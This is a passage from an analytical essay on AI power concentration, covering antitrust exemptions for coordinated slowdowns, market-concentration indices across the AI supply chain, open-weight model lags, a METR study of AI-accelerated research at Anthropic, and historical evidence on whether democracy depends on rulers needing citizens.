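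The second step is legally difficult in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some agreements as illegal without any weighing, including price-fixing and "naked" agreements among competitors to limit output. If four developers told one another about a new way to trick AI into helping hackers, they would probably not break this law. The two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a court might treat an agreement among the same four not to train a larger model before June as a limit on output.

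Such an agreement may be illegal even if the parties mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

Amodei's essay mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions" as one way the government could help. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request to let rival developers discuss joint limits on their pace. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI said that its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind required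 no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow development.

Critics think a cartel is forming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that a constraint Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage if the state imposes it on rivals. It also objects that Amodei did not explain how he arrived at his forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars in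 damage from a similar swarm of agents within six to twelve months. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards for the July test. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expects costly rules to keep new companies out.

Whether pacing AI development would entrench the leading developers depends on the rule. A ceiling on how capable any model may be would let followers catch up, while a limit on how fast each developer may improve would preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as the limit lasted. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would place little burden on a start-up far behind the frontier.

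Several options are narrower than a broad antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Antitrust agencies could also publish guidance or review a particular plan in advance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the unnamed experts opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby, and its group was too small and selective to represent antitrust experts in general. Guidance would leave companies exposed to private lawsuits, because it covers only what the agencies choose to prosecute.

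Each company can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, and a legislature can set limits for all of them without any agreement between competitors. Amodei himself called regulation of every American frontier developer the most effective method. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own rules, because Anthropic could abandon the plan whenever it became inconvenient. The case for an antitrust exemption would be strongest if the danger were urgent and no company could reduce it alone, the legislature were too slow to act, and an outside body had the power to decide when the slowdown ends.

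### Spreading power without giving everyone everything

Stanger proposes an alternative to both open access to everything and control by a few. She would require people to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, and leave the rest open to all. Operators would have to prove what software they were running, and would be unable to read what users did with it. Local institutions would run their own AI systems and connect them through shared technical standards. Users could move their history from one supplier to another, as they can with a phone number.

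This last proposal, portability, also addresses a weakness in the argument that competition will limit concentration. Someone who has spent months correcting and adapting one company's AI cannot currently take that work to a rival, so an equally good model at a lower price may not be a real alternative. Portability would fix this for individual users, but a ministry that has rebuilt its procedures around one supplier would need more than a copy of its past conversations.

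In Stanger's main example, a county historical society keeps a small AI system trained on local deeds, newspapers and recordings. Its answers cite the box and folder that hold the source. The system has limited computing power and shuts down after three years unless the society's board renews it. Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 civic institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. The federation would give people a source of information that the large developers do not control, but it could not compete with them in designing weapons or writing software.

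Stanger's plan also leaves somebody in charge of deciding which capabilities are dangerous and who may use them. She notes that new home computers will be able to run AI models close to the frontier. An identity check works when a company supplies the model over the internet, but it does little once people can download a model and change it. Wider ownership therefore conflicts with controlled access for the most dangerous capabilities, and her plan would need a rule for which capabilities nobody may release in open-weight models.

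Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* is more sceptical of replacing AI companies with community-run systems. Communities would need someone to pay for computers, set technical standards, settle disputes over data and protect them from richer competitors. Communities lack the money and legal authority to do all this by voluntary agreement. It is also unclear who belongs to the community affected by an AI system, and activists and professionals may dominate its meetings.

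The essay recommends overlapping institutions with limited powers, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how people manage shared resources. In eastern Spain, local associations of farmers divide the water in each canal, while a court in Valencia settles disputes between them. Similarly, a medical board could refuse to certify clinics that use unsafe AI, an insurer could charge them more, and a public hospital could decline to buy the system. A developer would have to satisfy all of these institutions, so capturing one regulator would not protect it.

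Professional bodies have interests of their own, as Stigler's work on occupational licensing suggests. Doctors might call an AI system unsafe because it threatened their income. Several institutions help little if they all share the same interest. Cosmos Institute accepts that governments would still have to coordinate on protecting model weights and limiting certain dangerous capabilities. It also concedes that no number of these institutions can undo the concentration of frontier development in a few companies. A hospital can refuse to buy a system, but it has no say over how the developer uses the same system in its own laboratories.

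## Is control of AI concentrated, and do leads last?

The number of AI developers matters because a hospital that rejects one developer's AI needs an alternative. People who worry about the AI market often conflate three claims: that a few firms lead, that the same firms will keep leading, and that market leadership will turn into political power. Each could be true without the others. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took turns leading for the next twenty years, few firms would lead but no single lead would last. A firm could also dominate its market for decades without gaining political power if a government decided what it sold and to whom.

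### How economists measure concentration

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares of a market:

*HHI* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000, while a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the index would rise to 3,800 if the largest of the four bought the smallest. Since 2023 American antitrust agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

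A market's concentration score depends on how the analyst defines the market. Dozens of models can summarise an email, but perhaps only two or three can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software. The analyst also can't tell from a high score alone whether a firm shut out its rivals or made a better product.

### Concentration from models down to minerals

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole supply chain, from AI models down to the metals in the chips, using figures as of July 2026. Akimitsu squared the share of each supplier named in the data but left out the combined share of the small ones, so each score is a minimum. In the table, high-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, advanced packaging joins that memory to the processor, and lithography machines print the circuits.

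| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% (one company) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
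| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

For AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the dominant company's market share, which is 86%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of every company's share, so it must be at least 86 squared, or 7,396. The dominant company is Nvidia, and Stead and Hobbs put its share of sales by value at 83% in the first quarter of 2026.

Akimitsu concludes that the public debate is mostly about the least concentrated layer, and that concentration rises upstream, towards the raw materials. The rise is uneven, since copper mining, near the bottom of the chain, has a concentration score of only 1,206, about the same as models. The cloud figure covers all cloud computing. For computing capacity used for AI, Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds.

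The mineral scores also treat each country as a single supplier, even if many companies operate there. That makes sense when the state can make the companies act together. China, for example, began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024.

A supplier of a cheap input has little power to raise the price of the finished product. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, tripling its price would raise that cost by only 0.2%. But a supplier that refused to sell any could stop production, so Akimitsu sees loss of supply as the main threat.

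Upstream suppliers can keep their lead for a long time even without natural scarcity to protect them. Gallium, for example, is present in aluminium ore. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and a new producer would risk being undercut too. American antitrust law is not much help, because blocking a merger does not create a second maker of lithography machines.

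### Why the score for models may be too low

Akimitsu's score for models is based on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send work to many companies' models. The score does not cover people who use a company's own chatbot, and it counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, rather than money.

The difference matters because prices vary widely. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, says that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, eight of the ten most used models by tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026 were open-weight. Yet closed providers, which don't release their models' weights, took 96% of OpenRouter's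 model revenue between May and September 2025.

Suppose one developer processes 20% of all tokens and five others process 16% each. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, measured by tokens, is 1,680, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. If the first developer charges $10 per million tokens and the others charge 50 cents, it collects 83% of the revenue, and the index measured by revenue is about 7,000. Token share indicates who does the routine work, but revenue share is a better guide to who can pay for the next round of chips and research.

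Frontier model releases are much more concentrated by country than by developer. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give a concentration index of about 4,000, compared with around 490 by developer. These counts give a minor model the same weight as a leading one, but Chinese models have also gained share in business use. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that their share of the tokens businesses use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

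The market for AI applications, such as legal research tools and coding assistants, can look more competitive than it is. A hundred applications with 1% of the market each would score only 100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. But if 60 of them ran on one developer's model, 30 on another's and 10 on a third's, the market for those models would score 4,600.

Some customers already have an alternative in place. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a Mozilla report in which 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% used open models, so at least 30% used both. These enterprises still may not be able to move everything from one to the other at short notice.

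### Turnover at the top

No company has held a secure lead. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on the firm's Intelligence Index with 60 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which tied at 57. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot came third on that index in July, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a related Artificial Analysis index.

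The leading group has changed less than the order within it. OpenAI and Anthropic were near the top throughout, and Moonshot's rise shows that a newcomer can get close to the leaders. Seven months is too short to tell whether the group is closed to newcomers.

Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At such rates, a company with a tenth of its rival's revenue would have about four-fifths of it after two years and would overtake it in the third. This is good evidence against a permanent commercial leader, but it is also consistent with one dominant company replacing another.

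### How far open-weight models trail

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes how the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the lag between open-weight and closed models released since May 2024. For each open-weight model, he finds the earliest public closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed version of a benchmark index, then counts the days between that model's release and the release of the open model's weights.

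Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model it matched when it came out. By 3 December 2026, it was still the best open-weight model, and that closed model was 93 days old. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release.

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. In Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, only slightly longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. But yaroslavvb uses another index from Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and finds that the gap fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 months for the leading open-weight model of June 2026. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Three or four months is a fair summary of the lag in general ability, but these figures do not show a steady trend towards zero.

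The lag is longer in cyberattack and defence, which matter more to anyone trying to seize power. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for earlier models. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

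Even a free model may be hard to run. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful processors. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below it. Open weights therefore reduce dependence on AI developers but leave most users dependent on chip and cloud companies.

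All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy. Developers also have stronger, unreleased models, so the published lags understate how far an outsider with the best open-weight model is behind the developers' own staff.

### How research feedback could make a lead last

If a developer's AI speeds up its AI research, the developer can build better AI sooner, which speeds up the research further. This could, but need not, turn a short lead into a lasting one.

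In a hypothetical example, one AI developer is three months behind another. Each improves by 10 points a month until it reaches 100 points, when its AI becomes good enough to double its pace. That pace doubles again at 160 points.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 6 | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| 9 | 280 | 160 | 120 |

The follower goes through the same stages three months later, so it stays three months behind. But the gap in ability quadruples, because three months of research now achieves much more. Even a short lead would therefore become more useful to someone plotting a coup.

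The lag itself grows only if something holds the follower back. Suppose that in month 6 the leader uses its revenue to buy up chips the follower needs, which halves the follower's pace. The follower would then reach 160 points in month 12, six months after the leader. A leader could have a similar effect by keeping its best models for its own research, leaving the follower with weaker ones.

Other forces would help the follower. Ideas leak, researchers change jobs, and when a company sells access to its best model, competitors can use it for their own research. Faster research may also run into limits, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, that let the follower catch up while the leader is stuck.

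### What METR found at Anthropic

Some evidence of this feedback now comes from inside a developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key employees.

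METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR very roughly attributed 80% of it to the use of AI.

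In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model made much larger claims, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The benchmark index has problems too, because it favours tasks with answers that are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

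METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers and was not yet doing the research by itself.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the public version at length, thezvi notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that some depended on redacted evidence.

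Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic knows ways to speed up research that some of its rivals do not, and its position depends partly on keeping them secret.

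METR's assessment compares Anthropic with its own past, and no other developer has been through the same study, so it does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from the others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI is also working towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. If OpenAI and Google have doubled their pace as well, all three could be as many months apart as before.

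If the assessment is right that the frontier now moves twice as fast, a three-month lag means missing as much progress as a six-month lag did before October 2025. Raschka's figures could then stay the same while the difference in ability doubled. This inference is rough, because METR's estimate includes unreleased models and Raschka's does not. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress has not changed.

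### From market leadership to political power

A large market share gives a company power over a government only if the government cannot easily do without the company or overrule it. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, but governments use export controls to decide which countries may buy them. By contrast, the Chinese state both controls the supply of gallium and decides when to cut it off.

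An AI developer that supplies an army's software and has no close rival could make demands of the government, while one that needs export licences and government contracts might have to accept the government's demands. A company can also use its profits to influence politics, even without a technical lead. The concentration index measures none of this, so neither a score of 5,000 nor a score of 1,000 for AI models would by itself show whether developers had political power.

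### What would settle the first two claims

To tell whether a few firms lead, researchers would need each developer's share of revenue and of the computing power used for AI, including what it keeps for its own research. They would also need to know how many ministries, banks and hospitals could replace their main supplier within, say, a month. If both sets of shares scored well above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and most of these institutions could not switch in that time, a few firms would lead in a way that gives them power. If the institutions could switch easily, a high score would be much less worrying.

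It will take several years of comparable figures to tell whether the same firms keep leading. The most useful figures would come from repeating studies like METR's every six months at every leading developer, using the same tests on their best unreleased models. If research feedback is making leads permanent, the top developer's lead over the next one should grow in both months and ability, and companies that fall out of the leading group should stop returning to it. Newcomers should keep joining that group if leads do not last, and the top developer should keep changing, both for models used internally and for those sold.

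## Does democracy depend on rulers needing many people?

A lasting lead in AI would threaten citizens most if a government could use it to replace them. Carvalho, Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues all suppose that people owe their political rights partly to rulers' need for workers, soldiers and taxpayers. History offers some tests of this idea, because that need has varied widely. Armies have ranged from thousands of soldiers to millions, and some governments have relied on oil revenue rather than taxes. But historians and economists have mostly studied how countries became democratic, while the fear about AI largely concerns countries that are already democratic.

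Being needed does not by itself give people political power. Planters in the American South depended on the labor of the people they enslaved. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates today, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have no vote, and the government can deport those who cause trouble. Workers gain leverage only if they can refuse to cooperate and their rulers would find it difficult to force or replace them.

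### The riots before Britain's Reform Act

If elites extend the vote to avoid revolution, people who have seen unrest up close should be more willing to support reform. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests this using the Swing riots, an uprising of English farm labourers that began in August 1830. Britain held a general election that summer, before the riots peaked, and another in the spring of 1831. The second was effectively a referendum on a bill to widen the vote, which had just passed a Commons vote by 302 to 301. The Whigs and Radicals supported the bill, and most Tories opposed it.

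Aidt and Franck located 2,818 riots and counted how many were within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot raised the reformers' share of the seats there by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for how the constituency had voted before. At that rate, the riots alone would have raised the reformers' share in the average constituency from 42.9% to 48.1%. The actual share in 1831 was 56.6%. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of the rise, although by these figures they explain 38%. Their other methods gave estimates two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole rise.

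Two findings suggest that the places that rioted were not already turning towards reform. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no measurable difference in 1831. The unrest also spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck used each constituency's walking distance from the village to pick out differences in rioting that had nothing to do with local politics. This method assumes that distance from Sevenoaks affected the election only through the riots, so they also allowed for links to London and the type of farming.

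The rioters gained nothing directly from the Reform Act of 1832. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but farm labourers were not among the new voters. Aidt and Franck think existing voters wanted to satisfy the middle-class reformers who might otherwise have used the labourers' anger. The election was only one of five obstacles the bill had to overcome, and the riots cannot explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform in the first place.

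A companion study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), weakens the case a little. It examined how members of Parliament voted on the bill in March 1831. Peaceful agitation influenced their votes, and so did self-interest, since members were more likely to support the bill if their county would gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence, but the rural riots had none. The riots may have influenced voters without influencing the politicians already in office. Evidence from other countries still supports the same conclusion as the 1831 election. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

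Many of the Swing rioters smashed threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. Farmers needed their labour less than before, but the rioters were still a threat because they could burn barns and might inspire others. The Whig government put the riots down by force, yet voters who had lived near the unrest still turned to reform. So people who lose their economic leverage can keep some political leverage, as long as unrest remains frightening and hard to suppress.

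### Reasons to share power without a threat

Elites may also widen the vote because it suits them. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that politicians with few voters to please can buy their votes individually with jobs and favours. This becomes too expensive as the electorate grows, so politicians turn to policies that benefit everyone, including elites.

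For example, suppose a town has a budget of 1,000 and 100 voters. A candidate could spend the budget on a sewer worth 15 to each resident, or promise favours worth 19.6 each to 51 voters. The favours are the better way to win, but the average voter gets only 10 from them, and nobody can be sure of being among the 51. If the town extends the vote to 400 people, a candidate needs 201 of them and can offer each only about 5 in favours, so promising the sewer becomes the better way to win. The original 100 voters now get 15 each, so they gain on average by giving up their monopoly on the vote, even if the other 300 never threatened anybody.

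British cities badly needed sewers in the 1830s. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Lizzeri and Persico show that local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, with much of it going to water, drains and paving. But poor relief fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. If the rich had given the poor the vote to buy off a revolution, we would expect more money to have gone to the poor.

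These trends fit the theory but don't prove it. Growing cities would have needed drains under any electoral system, and Lizzeri and Persico do not compare similar places with and without a wider vote, as Aidt and Franck could. Lizzeri and Persico also accept that fear of revolution may have played a part. The two accounts are compatible, since Aidt and Franck explain why reform won in 1831 and Lizzeri and Persico explain why part of the elite had wanted it for years.

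The sewer argument could still hold after automation, because it does not require the elite to need anyone's labour. It does require the rich to share a problem with everyone else, as they did when cholera spread from the poor districts of London to the wealthy ones. An elite with private clinics, guarded estates and machines to run them would have less to gain from public services.

Another motive for respecting elections might last longer. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015) argue in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* that members of an elite may respect elections because elections let them share power with one another in a way they can all trust. Rival owners of AI companies might want that too. But the theory is meant to explain countries that hold real elections without a free press or the rule of law, and that kind of democracy gives ordinary people much less than they have in most democracies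 now.

All these theories assume that elites knew what they were doing. Treisman examined every democratisation since 1800 for *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) and concluded that deliberate choice, whether to avoid revolution, motivate soldiers or provide public goods, can explain at most about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, he found, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and blundered. This seriously challenges theories that explain democracy as a deliberate bargain between rulers and ruled. However, his conclusion depends on judging what past rulers intended, which is often difficult, and a blunder matters only if somebody can exploit it. A ruler with an automated police force can survive more mistakes than one who relies on a wavering army to control a crowd.

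### Did mass armies bring the vote?

Rulers who need millions of soldiers have a reason to keep them willing to serve. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines when rulers needed armies that large, using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The analysis covers 443 cases, each a country at war in a given year.

Before railways, a very large army would have starved because it had to live off the land it marched through, but trains could carry food for millions of men. After 1859, when France first made major military use of railways, wartime armies were on average about 2 million larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. That share had averaged only 1.6% in the eighteenth century. After 1970, around the time that cruise missiles became practical, it fell by 2 percentage points, roughly back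 to where it had been. The French Revolution of 1789, which historians often credit with inventing the nation in arms, made no clear difference to army size across the great powers.

The evidence that railways enlarged armies is stronger than the evidence that missiles shrank them. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and Onorato and colleagues give reasons to think that governments did not generally build more track because they expected a war. They have no similar grounds for ruling out other explanations in the case of missiles. Few great powers fought wars after 1970, and the countries with cruise missiles also had nuclear weapons and differed in many other ways. The results also change considerably when both world wars are left out.

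Technology has already greatly reduced states' need for soldiers once. How this affected political rights is less clear. Onorato and colleagues find that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population, but this could mean that voters fight more willingly, or that governments reward those who fight. Prussia and Russia conscripted soldiers for generations without giving them much say in government. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, but did not introduce conscription until 1916. The 1918 reform, which gave the vote to all men and to most women over 30, fits far better with the idea that governments grant rights in return for military service.

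Rulers can also motivate soldiers by other means. In a paper presented in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites who switched from mercenaries to conscripts provided public goods, took less for themselves and tried to give the population a common national identity. These changes gave people better government and a nation to fight for, but did not in themselves give them the power to dismiss the government.

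The decades after 1970 provide the best evidence on whether rights outlast the need for soldiers. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, largely because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds can still vote. As the great powers came to need fewer soldiers, democracy spread to dozens more countries. If voting rights had depended on mass armies alone, they should have shrunk. But these governments still needed people to work and pay taxes. Automation might reduce that need too, and the end of the mass army did not test what would happen then.

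### Oil money and dictatorship

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil because both could free a government from relying on its citizens' work. According to the usual theory, a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and contracts, so people have less reason to demand a say in government and more reason to stay loyal. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), the political scientist Michael Ross judged that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

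Simply comparing countries with one another cannot establish whether relying on oil and minerals makes them less democratic. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and a history of weak government might make a country both autocratic and dependent on selling raw materials. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records that went back to 1800 for some countries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, they classed 45 as helped or unaffected and eight as possibly harmed.

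In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries provide almost no evidence of oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without that much oil became democratic at nearly the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often, or five times as often when the threshold was raised to $500 per person.

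They also objected to the count of 53 countries because it did not compare oil states with countries without oil. Most oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but so did most of the world, and the countries without oil democratized further and faster.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change around 1980 to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies controlled most of the oil industry outside the West and kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to offer better terms. Rulers only then gained the revenue that, according to the theory, makes them independent of their people.

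Menaldo argued in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that weak states turn to oil because they are bad at collecting other revenue, so weak institutions cause both the dependence on oil and the lack of democracy. Andersen and Ross's method allows for lasting differences between countries, and their result survives several changes of method, but it rests on only about 25 years. During that period communism collapsed, and many autocracies with little oil fell for reasons unrelated to revenue. Oil's effect on democracy is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

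If the timing is right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. While AI companies keep them, governments still have to tax wages and spending, and the main danger is the companies' power. A government that nationalised the leading developers, or taxed them so heavily that it needed little other revenue, would be more like an oil state after 1973. Many people favour such taxes to support workers who lose their jobs. The history of oil states is a reason to design these taxes so that the ruler cannot decide alone how to spend the money.

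### Why Norway stayed a democracy

Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as countries whose economies benefited from natural wealth while many others did badly. Both also remained democracies. When an oil company made the first big discovery in Norwegian waters in 1969, Norway had had an elected parliament since 1814 and universal suffrage since 1913. It also had independent courts, strong unions and officials used to collecting taxes from everyone.

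These institutions decided what to do with the money. Norway's parliament set up a fund in 1990 to invest the state's oil income abroad, and later limited what the government could normally spend from it each year to the fund's expected return. The fund now pays for roughly a quarter of the government's budget, and ordinary taxes pay for most of the rest. Norway thus chose to keep relying on its taxpayers. Venezuela, by contrast, became a major oil exporter decades before it established a lasting democracy in 1958, and an elected president dismantled that democracy after 1999.

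Botswana is a less clear-cut example. It held its first elections in 1965, shortly before the discovery of its great diamond deposits, and has held free elections ever since. Yet one party governed for 58 years. Voters always had the formal power to remove it, but they did so only in 2024, when diamond sales slumped and money ran short.

A handful of countries is too few to prove that the order of events was decisive. Norway was also rich, equal and peaceful before it found oil. Still, the order is encouraging for countries such as the United States and Britain, which would receive an AI windfall with old institutions already in place. Researchers have found that autocracies with oil are slower to become democratic, but they have found much less evidence that oil brings down established democracies.

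The parallel with oil states fails because they still need workers. Oil paid for the Norwegian state, but the state still needed people to teach children, treat patients and serve in the army. Norwegians could still strike, and the oil workers themselves became powerful. Even the Gulf monarchies need citizens for their police and armies, and foreigners for nearly everything else. Earlier machines also created new work as they destroyed old work, so no government in the past two centuries has been able to do without its population altogether. Advanced AI might both supply a government's revenue and do its work, and oil states offer no evidence about that combination.

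### Facial recognition and protest in China

The argument about unrest assumes that suppressing it is expensive. Carvalho argues that AI is making it cheaper, citing *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja and colleagues matched Chinese police forces' purchases of facial recognition with more than 9,000 incidents of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. Purchases rose in the months after local unrest.

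The researchers used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced protests. Fine weather normally brings more protests, but the increase was smaller in places that had already bought more of the technology. Facial recognition companies also produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract, including products for commercial customers. Unrest led governments to buy the technology, and their purchases helped to pay for better AI.

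This is the most direct evidence that AI can weaken people's power to threaten a government, but it has limits. News reports miss many protests in a country that censors them, and they might miss more where surveillance is heavy, which would make the technology look more effective than it is. China was also already an autocracy. Human officers still have to arrest the protesters that cameras identify. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions the next month. Other pressures, including a weak economy and an outbreak that was already spreading, may have mattered as much as the protests.

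Facial recognition therefore seems to have made repression easier, though not effortless. For a democracy, the finding is a warning about what the police could do with such systems if courts and elections stopped restraining them. It does not show that buying the systems removes those restraints.

### What if rulers could manufacture consent?

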